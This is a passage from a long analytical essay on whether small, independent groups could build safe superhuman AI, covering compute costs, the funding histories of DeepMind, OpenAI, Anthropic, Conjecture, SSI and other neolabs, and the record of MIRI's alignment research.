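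A small organisation would be at a disadvantage with improvements that help only at the scale of Grok 4 or beyond, and it might not recognise one if it found it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that is transformative at large scale may look modest at small scale, or even do harm. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review in which a University of Chicago team found that the largest advances have historically taken a lot of compute to develop and validate.

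*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of the problem as the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is ability, *A* is the quality of the available algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *A* rises from 10 to 100, a developer with 100 units of compute goes from an ability of 1,000 to 10,000, while a developer with one unit stays at 1 because it lacks the compute to use the better algorithms.

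The same work also offers an explanation that is more hopeful for small groups. Algorithms may favour large scale because their inventors were adding compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. If so, researchers with little hardware might find methods that suit it. Byrnes is betting on something like this, although he can point to the brain as an example and they could not.

The question also bears on Yudkowsky's hope that a seed AI would do most of the work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a scenario in which software progress accelerates on fixed hardware after AI takes over AI research. If that is possible, AI could become extremely powerful very quickly despite a shortage of chips. But if the important advances need large experiments, as the Chicago review suggests, automated researchers would have to wait for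 computers, as human ones do. Even in the first case, a small group would benefit only if it could build or rent AI good enough to do the research.

### Following is cheaper than being first

A rapid fall in the price of a given ability helps a group that can wait. If a model costs $38 million to train and the compute needed falls threefold a year, another developer could match it two years later for about $4 million, assuming hardware rental prices stay the same. If the compute needed falls twentyfold a year, the price would be under $100,000.

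The follower gets this discount partly because it can build on the leader's work. It can use the leader's model to generate high-quality training data for a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, and it may be able to read how the leader built its model. Even if the leader publishes nothing, the follower knows that the ability is achievable and worth paying for. A group that has to build the first superhuman AI can expect none of this help at the decisive step, because no such AI would exist to copy.

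A small organisation can at most apply what others have published to its own attempt, and its richer rivals can do the same. If everyone's methods become three times as efficient, a company with 95 times the hardware keeps its 95-fold advantage. Grok 4's compute was roughly 95 times what $10 million buys at October's price for completed rentals. To match Grok 4 with that budget, the small organisation would need methods 95 times as efficient as xAI's. That means being about four years ahead of xAI if efficiency improves threefold a year, or about two years ahead if it improves tenfold.

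The gap may be somewhat easier to close than this suggests, because the critic of MIRI's analysis said Grok's developer used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. But to be first, the same group would have to do better than Grok 4 and keep its methods from the companies with more hardware until it had finished. MIRI's much higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year doesn't help here, since it measures how quickly the compute needed by followers falls.

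The discount is worthless in the scenario that Yudkowsky planned for, because the group would get it only after someone else had won. If AI improves gradually instead, building a friendly one two years late at a tenth of the price could be a sensible plan. But people who care nothing for safety would also build AI at the lower price, which would make the world more dangerous even for a careful group that came second.

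### What universities could contribute

Universities mostly lack the hardware an attempt would need, although critics who told the Singularity Institute to work with academia assumed that universities had what it lacked. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports a survey of how many GPUs language researchers in universities and companies could use. Fifteen respondents (6.6 per cent) had more than a hundred each, and together they had 85.6 per cent of all the GPUs in the survey. The 87.8 per cent of respondents with the least access had only 9.7 per cent of the GPUs, and students had the fewest.

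*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describes the hardware most academics in the field want. Thousands of researchers and students adapt or run existing models, for which four to eight H100s are typically enough, and few need hundreds of GPUs for weeks. A university group running eight H100s all year would get about 10^23 FLOP, and at that rate would need almost 200 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4.

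Eight GPUs are still enough for small experiments like those in Chen and colleagues' study of automated safety research. The language researchers at small companies had among the fewest GPUs but reported the least trouble running their experiments, presumably because they had chosen work that fitted their machines. A small safety group could sensibly share a university's hardware for small experiments.

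Academics who want to train a model from scratch can pay for more chips or wait longer, which is the trade-off in the title of *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). At October's price, $100,000 buys about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, and eight H100s produce about half as much in 100 days. Even 5 × 10^22 FLOP is less than 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

Public supercomputers can supply far more. ETH Zurich and EPFL trained Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the training at about 15 trillion tokens and 6 million GPU-hours on 4,096 chips. That is two months of continuous use, and would cost about $16 million at October's price for an H100. By the formula, the training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's total and about a third of GPT-4's, but only an eightieth of Grok 4's.

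Apertus shows that researchers outside the large companies can train a substantial model when a government provides the computer. A university partner might therefore be most useful to an independent group as a way to apply for time on such a machine. The application would go to a public body with its own priorities, and the group would compete with climate scientists and physicists for a share. Even two months' use of the whole computer would leave the group far behind the frontier.

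## What small laboratories did when they needed capital

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each began with a small staff and founders who worried about what superhuman AI might do. All three came to need far more money and computing power than their first supporters could give, and each turned to a technology giant within four years. Conjecture, a London company with a similar outlook, never had a backer of that size. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) raised billions from investors and, two years after its founding, made a deal with Nvidia.

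| Organisation and founding year | Staff | Money raised before the deal | Deal with a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | At least 50 (2014) | More than $50 million | Google bought it in 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million |
| OpenAI, 2015 | About 100 (2019) | About $130 million in donations | Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 |
| Anthropic, 2021 | About 40 (2022) | About $700 million | Google invested a reported $300 million by early 2023, and Amazon promised up to $4 billion that September |
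| Conjecture, 2022 | A few dozen at most | At least $10 million | None |
| SSI, 2024 | More than 50 (2026) | About $3 billion | Nvidia invested a reported $5 billion in 2026 |

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI. The Singularity Institute helped it get started. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, whose fund became their first large investor. Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, also invested.

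Hassabis has explained the sale of DeepMind to Google mainly as a way to speed up the research, because Google had the computers and he could stop spending time raising money. The founders asked for safety terms in return, and Google agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a separate agreement would give that board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

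Outsiders had difficulty checking these terms because Google never disclosed who sat on the board. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for more legal independence, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

DeepMind had little bargaining power by then. It lost about £470 million in 2018, far more than it had ever raised as an independent company, and Google covered the losses. A laboratory that depends on its owner for that much money every year can't easily threaten to leave if the owner neglects a promise about safety.

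### OpenAI

Musk and others started OpenAI partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, lists Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and a small group of researchers as the founders. They made it a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return for anyone. Backers pledged $1 billion, but only about $130 million arrived.

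By OpenAI's account, its leaders realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute. Musk wanted to own a majority and be chief executive, and later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. The others refused, and he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to them that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources. He thought even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

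In March 2019, OpenAI's leaders created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, saying that they would have to invest billions in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested four months later and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

The nonprofit kept legal control, and in November 2023 its board, which included Sutskever, used it to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Almost all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Legal control was of little use to the directors because they could not keep the company running without its employees, who had a financial stake in it, or Microsoft, its main supplier of compute.

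In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap on profits and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. Musk had sued in 2024, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, but in March 2025 a federal judge declined to block the conversion while the case went on.

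OpenAI is strong evidence that a group relying on donations cannot stay at the frontier. Musk and his opponents agreed on this but disagreed about who should control the money. The nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the company it had created.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. They wanted a company that put safety at the centre of its work while training larger and larger models. Amodei has said it made more sense to pursue their own vision than to keep arguing with somebody else's.

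Anthropic's first money came from people who shared that concern. Tallinn led a $124 million funding round in May 2021. Another $580 million followed in April 2022, most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which collapsed that November. Within two years of Anthropic's founding, Google was both an investor and a cloud partner. When Amazon invested later in 2023, it became Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic agreed to train models on Amazon's own chips.

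Anthropic gave up less formal control than DeepMind or OpenAI did. It was a public benefit corporation from early on, Google and Amazon took minority stakes, and a trust whose members own no shares gained the power to choose a growing number of the directors. The founders had seen what happened at OpenAI and had time to design a structure to avoid it. They could also bargain with two rival cloud companies, while OpenAI had committed itself to one.

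Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Zvi's *AI #190*, so it no longer depends on the goodwill of a few donors. But it now has to earn enormous sums to pay for its computers, including those it rents from SpaceX. In November it sold shares to the public (Zvi, *AI #195*), and its new shareholders may care mostly about profit. None of this proves that Anthropic has become less careful, but stopping work on a dangerous model would now cost its shareholders, suppliers and staff a great deal, whereas in 2021 it would have disappointed a few donors and investors.

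### Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in 2022. Leahy and Black had helped run EleutherAI, a volunteer group that trained open-weight language models. The founders planned to pay for alignment research by selling products, and to keep private any results that might help others build dangerous AI. Early investors included Daniel Gross, who later co-founded SSI.

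Conjecture's main technical idea was Cognitive Emulation. Its researchers hoped to limit what an AI could do and make it reason in ways people can follow and control, as Akshita Singh explains in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* That would require designing the whole system differently, much as Yudkowsky had wanted.

The company has not produced a rival to the frontier models. Its people have probably had more influence in politics. Andrea Miotti, who had led its policy work, founded ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Leahy became a prominent advocate of the same cause. MIRI had similarly turned from research to campaigning.

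Conjecture's history is weak evidence about whether its technical idea was sound. With about $10 million, the company could not have tested Cognitive Emulation at the scale of the systems it hoped to replace. Investors may have judged the idea poor or preferred companies that promised to grow faster.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc.

SSI comes closest to the Singularity Institute's original plan, but with far more money. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Gross and Daniel Levy, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). SSI describes its purpose as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It calls itself a "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it would build superintelligence directly and sell nothing before then.

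Safe Superintelligence's founding statement promised a small team undistracted by management or product cycles, and a business model that would protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the founders had not made clear how the company would cover its costs and earn investors a return.

The statement also committed SSI to advancing its AI's abilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Yudkowsky had expected safety to slow a careful project down. SSI could avoid that slowdown only if the same discoveries made its AI both safer and more capable, which Sutskever thinks might happen.

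### Why Sutskever thought research mattered more again

Sutskever set out his reasoning in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies improved their models by making them larger and adding more data and compute. Companies liked this because it was a low-risk way to invest, much less risky than paying researchers to come up with new ideas.

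He thought the recipe had made everyone do the same thing, leaving more companies than ideas. He expected ordinary text to train on to run out, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the existing methods would keep improving for some time and earn a lot of money, but would not produce the kind of AI he wanted to build.

Sutskever thought the main fault of current models was that they generalise much worse than people. A model may do very well on a difficult programming test, then fix one bug by introducing another, and fix that one by bringing back the first. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He and Patel agreed that a student who did well after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

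Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, since our ancestors needed to do both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming well, and our ancestors did neither until very recently. Sutskever inferred that humans have a better general method of learning, and that a machine could have one too. His argument resembles Byrnes's argument from the cortex, and neither shows that SSI will find the method. Sutskever said he had ideas about the method that he could not discuss in public. He also conceded that neurons may do more computing than people think, which would make the task harder.

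He argued from history that a laboratory with modest hardware could make the discovery. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program he worked on, used two GPUs. No single experiment in the transformer's development used more than 64 GPUs of 2017, which he thought might equal about two of today's. In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to show that the ideas worked. He argued that computers are now big enough that a researcher may not need the largest one to prove an idea.

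Patel objected that people came to trust the transformer because it kept working as they gave it more compute. He asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which supports his objection.

Sutskever replied that SSI's research budget was larger than it looked. SSI had raised $3 billion. Its rivals had raised more but spent much of it on running models for customers, and on engineers, salespeople and research into product features. Patel answered that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, about twice what SSI had raised in total. Sutskever said that what mattered was how a company used its compute, and that the larger companies divided theirs among many kinds of work.

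He made a reasonable case that a few dozen people with one promising idea can afford to test it properly, but he did not claim that they could afford to build a superintelligence with it. In the same interview he accepted that more compute helps anyone who wants to build the best system, especially when everyone is using similar methods. A small laboratory might therefore find the missing idea and still need a giant computer to turn it into a superintelligence.

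### A less direct route

By the time of the interview, Sutskever had doubts about the straight-shot plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go directly to superintelligence, he said "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of the "rat race", because competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he forecast 5 to 20 years for an AI that could learn as well as a person. A company with no income may not be able to wait that long. When asked how SSI would make money, he said it was concentrating on research and the answer would reveal itself.

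Sutskever's other doubt was about safety. Over the previous year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because even people who work on AI find it hard to imagine a very powerful one. He thought seeing such a system would affect governments and the public far more than reading an essay about it. Patel added that engineers had made aircraft and Linux safer largely by seeing how they failed in use, and saw no reason superintelligence should be different. Sutskever said he would release even a straight-shot superintelligence in stages.

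Yudkowsky would presumably reply that a plane crash leaves people alive to investigate it. Sutskever's plan looks safer if the first version is closer to what he described, a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but learns any job quickly. People could watch it learn, but they would have less time than with a human apprentice, because copies of the AI could learn many jobs at once and combine what they had learned.

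It is also unclear whether SSI's AI would be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. Sutskever suggested building an AI that cares about sentient life in general. He thought this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI itself would be sentient. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so humans might count for very little. Sutskever agreed that this might not be the best goal but said it belonged on a short list of ideas for companies to consider. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest AIs but did not know how to impose one.

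Sutskever's most interesting suggestion was that poor generalisation may explain both why alignment is hard and why models make foolish mistakes. An AI that learns human values from examples has to apply them correctly in situations it has never met, so poor generalisation would make its values unreliable. Better generalisation might improve both safety and ability, though Sutskever admitted that nobody yet knew whether it would. An AI could also understand human values without sharing them, which was the worry behind Muehlhauser's argument with Goertzel.

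Sutskever thought several companies would create very powerful AIs at about the same time, and that the first AI to appear would show the others that something new was possible, but not how to do it. If so, SSI wouldn't have to beat everyone. But it would control only its own AI, and Sutskever wanted the first several to care about people.

### The deal with Nvidia

Sutskever had already turned down a chance to get more resources for SSI by selling it to Meta, which made its offer while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. But Gross, one of SSI's three founders and then its chief executive, left for Meta. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else from SSI had followed Gross to Meta.

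In July 2026 SSI and NVIDIA (2026) announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia would invest in the company and give it access to its new Vera Rubin computers, which would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. SSI expected this to take 12 months, reports Cristian Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Sutskever gave his reason for wanting the hardware in the announcement. SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", he said, and "having access to a big NVIDIA computer will let us do so". Levy wrote that "deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer". ("Cracked" is slang for extremely skilled.)

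The companies did not disclose the price, but Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. Citing The Economist, Singh gives a total of $8 billion, which matches Nvidia's $5 billion plus the $3 billion Sutskever said he had raised earlier. With just over 50 employees, SSI would have had up to $160 million for each. At October's H100 rental price, $5 billion would pay for the compute of about five Grok 4s.

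Eight months earlier, Sutskever had said that SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas. The deal is consistent with that, since he may have proved one to his own satisfaction and now wanted to build with it. But it shows that even the laboratory with the strongest belief in ideas over scale wanted scale once it had an idea it trusted. The Singularity Institute's critics had rightly expected that a small team would need a large organisation's hardware, though the team itself could stay small, as Yudkowsky had believed.

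SSI did not announce any loss of control, and neither company mentioned a board seat for Nvidia. But Nvidia's staff saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before Nvidia invested, and the two companies will work together on Nvidia's present and future computers. Until then SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, so it has moved from one giant supplier to another. Globes expected SSI to return the investment by buying Nvidia's processors, and reported an estimate that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If that estimate is right, SSI was under the commercial pressure that its founders had promised to avoid.

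### The launch that did not come

In early August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. On 25 August Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, another SSI investor, wrote that he had just received access to the most important new model of the year. He did not name it, but 机器之心 reported that people online quickly concluded it was SSI's. A commentator added an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training.

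The parameters of today's models stay fixed after training, and a model that reads a new document loses its contents when the conversation ends. Globes reported speculation that SSI's model could change its own parameters as it read. Earlier attempts at this had made models forget what they knew or lose their safety training, and unnamed experts supposed that SSI had solved these problems.

If an AI kept changing itself, its developers would need to make sure its goals survived the changes, which is a version of the problem Yudkowsky explained to Baez. A solution would be a real advance towards Friendly AI. But SSI had published no research by then, and everyone who vouched for the unreleased model had heard about it privately. Some of them had money at stake. August ended without a launch, and SSI had apparently still not released a model by early December.

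SSI has gone two and a half years without a product, which is consistent with its original plan but also with failed research. Investors have valued SSI as if it were likely to succeed. Nvidia's decision after looking at the work is some evidence in SSI's favour, though Nvidia also gains a large customer whether or not SSI builds superintelligence.

### Neolabs

SSI is the best known of the neolabs, which are recent, research-first AI companies with few staff and large private investment. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial, and slightly more than half had published code, often just to demonstrate their research. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion in funding over three years. The firm sees this as proof that established companies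 are no longer the only ones with frontier ambitions, but it has an obvious interest in persuading other investors of this.

The average in The Economist's count is about $800 million. If the total includes all of SSI's $8 billion, the other 28 neolabs have raised an average of about $540 million each. That is a large sum by the early Singularity Institute's standards, but not enough to pay for Grok 4's compute at October's prices. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) argued that the compute, data and tolerance for long losses that a company needs at the frontier all favour Google, Microsoft and Meta.

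A neolab can also lose the people its value depends on. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab at a valuation of $12 billion. In January 2026, two of its cofounders and another member of the founding team returned to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Losing three senior researchers can change the direction of a company with a few dozen employees, though it would hardly slow one with thousands.

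Thinking Machines also shows how a neolab may drift from a single research goal. It launched Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune AI models, which brings in income but also places new demands on its staff. Other neolabs lose their independence altogether. Zvi reported in October that Nvidia was to buy Reflection. Inflection AI, which Suleyman co-founded after leaving DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion, but that was not enough to keep it going as an independent frontier developer, and Microsoft hired him and most of his staff in 2024.

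### The missing failures

We can't tell from these histories how often small groups succeed. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they did well, and the neolabs on The Economist's list had already persuaded investors to support them. A group of four people who ran out of savings after 18 months may have left only an abandoned website. Radical Ventures calls OpenAI and Anthropic "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier. They do show that it is possible, but to estimate the odds, an investor would also need to know how many similar teams had tried.

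The missing records may also make capital seem more necessary than it is. Outsiders usually judge a laboratory by the size and ability of its models, and building large, capable models takes money. A few people who made a useful theoretical discovery, or who decided that their project was too dangerous to finish, would not appear in the comparison. Neither would a team now working in secret on the kind of brain-like method that Byrnes has in mind.

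No group is known to have reached the frontier without a rich owner, investor or cloud partner. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with far less compute than its rivals, but it belonged to a hedge fund. OpenCog and Conjecture were both short of money. They are among the few small projects whose difficulties are well documented, largely because their founders wrote so much in public.

A fairer test would list groups when they start and follow all of them. The 29 neolabs that The Economist counted come close to such a list, because most of their outcomes were still unknown at the time. In a few years, their record should give a rough failure rate for small laboratories that found investors, though not for those that never did.

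## Whether a few people working apart can supply the ideas

If AGI mainly lacks a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky believed, a small group may not need much hardware until it has found them. The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, is the most direct test of whether such a group can find them. By its own account, it focused from 2000 until about 2022 on technical research meant to let people build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It chose its own problems, and in its later years it had plenty of money.

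### MIRI's budget and staff

Muehlhauser said that a serious Friendly AI team would cost at least a few million dollars a year. MIRI was spending that much by 2018, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Audited accounts in MIRI's *Financial Statements* extend the record to 2025.

| Year | Spending | Staff and main work |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $0.6 million | Essays, conferences and recruiting |
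| 2014 | $0.9 million | First mathematical research agenda |
| 2017 | $2.1 million | Start of a new programme that relied more on software |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Largest team, with about 20 researchers |
| 2022 | $5.3 million | 32 employees, after cuts to research |
| 2025 | $7.7 million | Mostly public communication and policy |

The number of researchers in 2020 comes from the institute's hiring plans, and the staff count for 2022 comes from Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a summary of that year's filing. The institute grew faster than it had intended. MIRI (2018) expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019 and at most $5.5 million, but it spent $6.1 million. It could also afford high salaries. In 2019 it paid Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer, $428,513 and Yudkowsky $147,697.

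The money came from a few large donors. One foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in support that the institute listed for 2020. In 2021 the institute's income rose to $25.6 million, partly because of a gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. That was more than the institute had spent in the previous five years combined, but by then its leaders had lost faith in their main research programme.

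From 2010 to 2022 the institute spent about $40 million, roughly enough to pay for GPT-4's training compute at October's price for completed rentals. That was a generous budget for a group of mathematicians, but it would have been far too small for a group that also had to train a frontier model.

### From software to mathematics

The institute's first technical project, the programming language Flare, ended in 2003 without leading to a seed AI. MIRI (2024) describes the years from about 2006 to 2012 as mainly an effort to build communities of people who cared about such risks and reasoned well. But in 2006 the institute was still asking for money on its website to create a self-improving AI. Its 2023 tax filing, as reproduced in Lucidodata's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, still lists among the charity's purposes implementing, "as necessary", a smarter-than-human intelligence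 with humane, stable goals.

The mathematical work that began in 2013 led to a 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Theories of rational choice usually treat the person choosing as separate from the world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI would be part of the world it acts on, so it would have to reason about itself. It would also be too small to hold a complete model of that world, and its parts might work against one another. The institute wanted to describe such a reasoner exactly.

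It did not expect the answers to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He compared the state of alignment to the study of infinity before the nineteenth-century mathematician Georg Cantor. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you add eight to infinity, whereas a student today can learn to avoid the confusion. Soares hoped to clear up similar confusion about words such as "optimisation" and "goal" before anyone built an AGI.

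### Logical induction

The institute's best-known success of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published in 2016. It concerns how to be uncertain about mathematics. Asked whether a digit of pi that nobody has calculated is a 7, a sensible person would put the chance at 10 per cent. But standard probability theory requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows, and the digit follows from the definition of pi. The theory therefore allows only 0 or 100 per cent, which is no help to a reasoner that has not had time to do the calculation.

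Garrabrant and his co-authors treated probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if someone proves the statement and nothing if someone disproves it. If the market keeps selling shares in "this digit is a 7" for 5 cents, for one distant digit after another, a trader can keep buying them. About a tenth of the shares will pay out, so the trader will make an average profit of 5 cents a share for ever.

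A logical inductor is a program that sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It does this by simulating more and more possible traders, giving each a budget, and looking for prices at which their combined trades would make no money. In the example, the price has to settle at about 10 cents.

"Logical Induction" proves that this one requirement makes the prices become consistent probabilities in the long run. The requirement also implies that the inductor learns patterns in mathematics long before it can prove the individual cases, and that it can hold reasonable beliefs about its own future beliefs. This last ability bears on the old problem of how an AI could trust a successor that reasons as it does, because the AI could rely on well-founded confidence instead of proof.

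The inductor is much too slow for practical use, and the theorems don't establish how long it takes to become reliable. Soares readily admitted that machine-learning researchers had no use for it. He was excited because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. So a handful of people at a small charity did have an original idea, and any mathematician could check the proof. But the idea was about reasoning in general, and it left most of the work of designing a Friendly AI undone.

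### The programme that began in 2017

According to Soares, only a rather unusual kind of mathematician could contribute to the mathematical agenda. In 2017 the institute started a second programme that good engineers could also help with. Its staff tested their intuitions about how a mind could work by writing software, much of it in Haskell, a language suited to mathematical reasoning about programs. Recruits did not need a doctorate or machine learning experience.

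The boldest part of the programme was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all of today's neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error. The finished network performs well in training, but nobody has chosen how it works inside. Soares worried that it might acquire goals its makers had not intended. He pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet produced people who use birth control.

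The institute wanted a method as general as gradient descent that also produced systems people could understand and direct from the beginning. The new method did not have to be as fast or efficient. Soares said it would not be picking out pictures of cats any time soon, and that most outsiders would probably consider the work purely academic. But he wrote that nobody at the institute expected the research to end soon, and some people hoped it would open a way to attack every basic problem in alignment. He also said that he had stumbled on a solution to the original form of the self-modification problem that Yudkowsky had described to Baez, and that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

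Two years later the institute stopped making the programme its main effort. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it. They thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before somebody built an AGI. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others began looking for a new approach.

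Public mathematical research continued. In 2020 Garrabrant published a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy developed a theory of how to reason when every possibility one has considered may be wrong. But by its own later account, MIRI cut back its alignment research over the next two years, and in 2023 it made policy and public communication its priorities.

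The accounts show the change. Between 2024 and 2025, spending on outreach rose from $1.8 million to $3.8 million, while spending on research fell from $3.2 million to $1.8 million. Advertising spending rose from $250 to $350,309. Much of the work still classed as research is on governance, such as drafting an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. In a note to the same accounts, the institute still describes its method as studying the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behaviour.

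### Why it didn't work

Soares was unsure whether his team had carried out the plan badly, whether the underlying theory was flawed, or whether the subject was too difficult. Judging by the institute's record, a shortage of money is among the least likely explanations, at least for the last few years of the programme.

The institute may have had too few people. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people anywhere had tried to develop original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest. Einstein made rapid progress once he dropped that belief. If alignment is like this, the institute's failure is weak evidence about what another small group might do with different assumptions, and funding several such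 groups would be better than enlarging one. The institute nearly doubled its research staff in about a year and abandoned the programme within months, though the newcomers had had little time to make a difference.

Isolation is also a plausible cause. Soares had defended working apart by arguing that new concepts often come from small communities and that researchers thought more freely in closed retreats. His favourite example was Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. But Maxwell, a university academic, could build on Faraday's experiments because Faraday had published them for decades. Their work shows how much two people can do, but it is a poor example of working in isolation.

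The institute kept most of its new results private from 2018, and Soares acknowledged that this would mean less criticism from other scientists and fewer chances to try out recruits. An outsider might have spotted a flaw in the programme sooner. But isolation can't explain everything, because the institute had published its earlier mathematics and invited outsiders to work on it, and that had produced theorems but no design for a safe AI.

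The approach now looks like a poor choice. While the institute was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, companies were using gradient descent to train larger and larger language models. MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected and made it seem more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. An alternative would have had to be ready within a few years and attractive enough that companies would abandon a method that was making them rich. The programme would therefore probably have had little influence even if it had worked, but this doesn't explain why it failed to reach its own, more modest goals.

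Finally, the problem may be too hard for anyone alive. Yudkowsky and Soares now think that humanity should not attempt alignment until it has found ways to make people cleverer. If they are right, a university or a large company would have failed too, and the institute's size did not cause its failure. People whose project has failed have an obvious reason to like this explanation. It is also very difficult to test, since only a success would refute it. Some of their colleagues were more hopeful. Lisa Thiergart, for instance, thought research was still the institute's main strength and argued for keeping a substantial focus on it.

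The wrong-approach explanation has the most evidence behind it, because the industry visibly adopted a different method. But the institute had only about three years with both ample funding and a programme that engineers could join, which is a short trial for an attempt to replace the foundations of machine learning.

### Important ideas from small teams

Small teams have come up with some of the most important ideas in modern AI, usually inside large institutions. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto and trained it in less than a week on two gaming graphics cards. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, which allowed a program five guesses at the main object in each photograph, AlexNet missed 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

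They owned their hardware and needed no investors, so in those respects they were as independent as the Singularity Institute hoped to be. But the university supported them, their type of neural network dated from the 1980s, and they relied on more than a million photographs that Fei-Fei Li's team had collected and many online workers had labelled. The contest also gave them an outside judge. An isolated group with the same idea and two cards would have had nothing comparable to train on.

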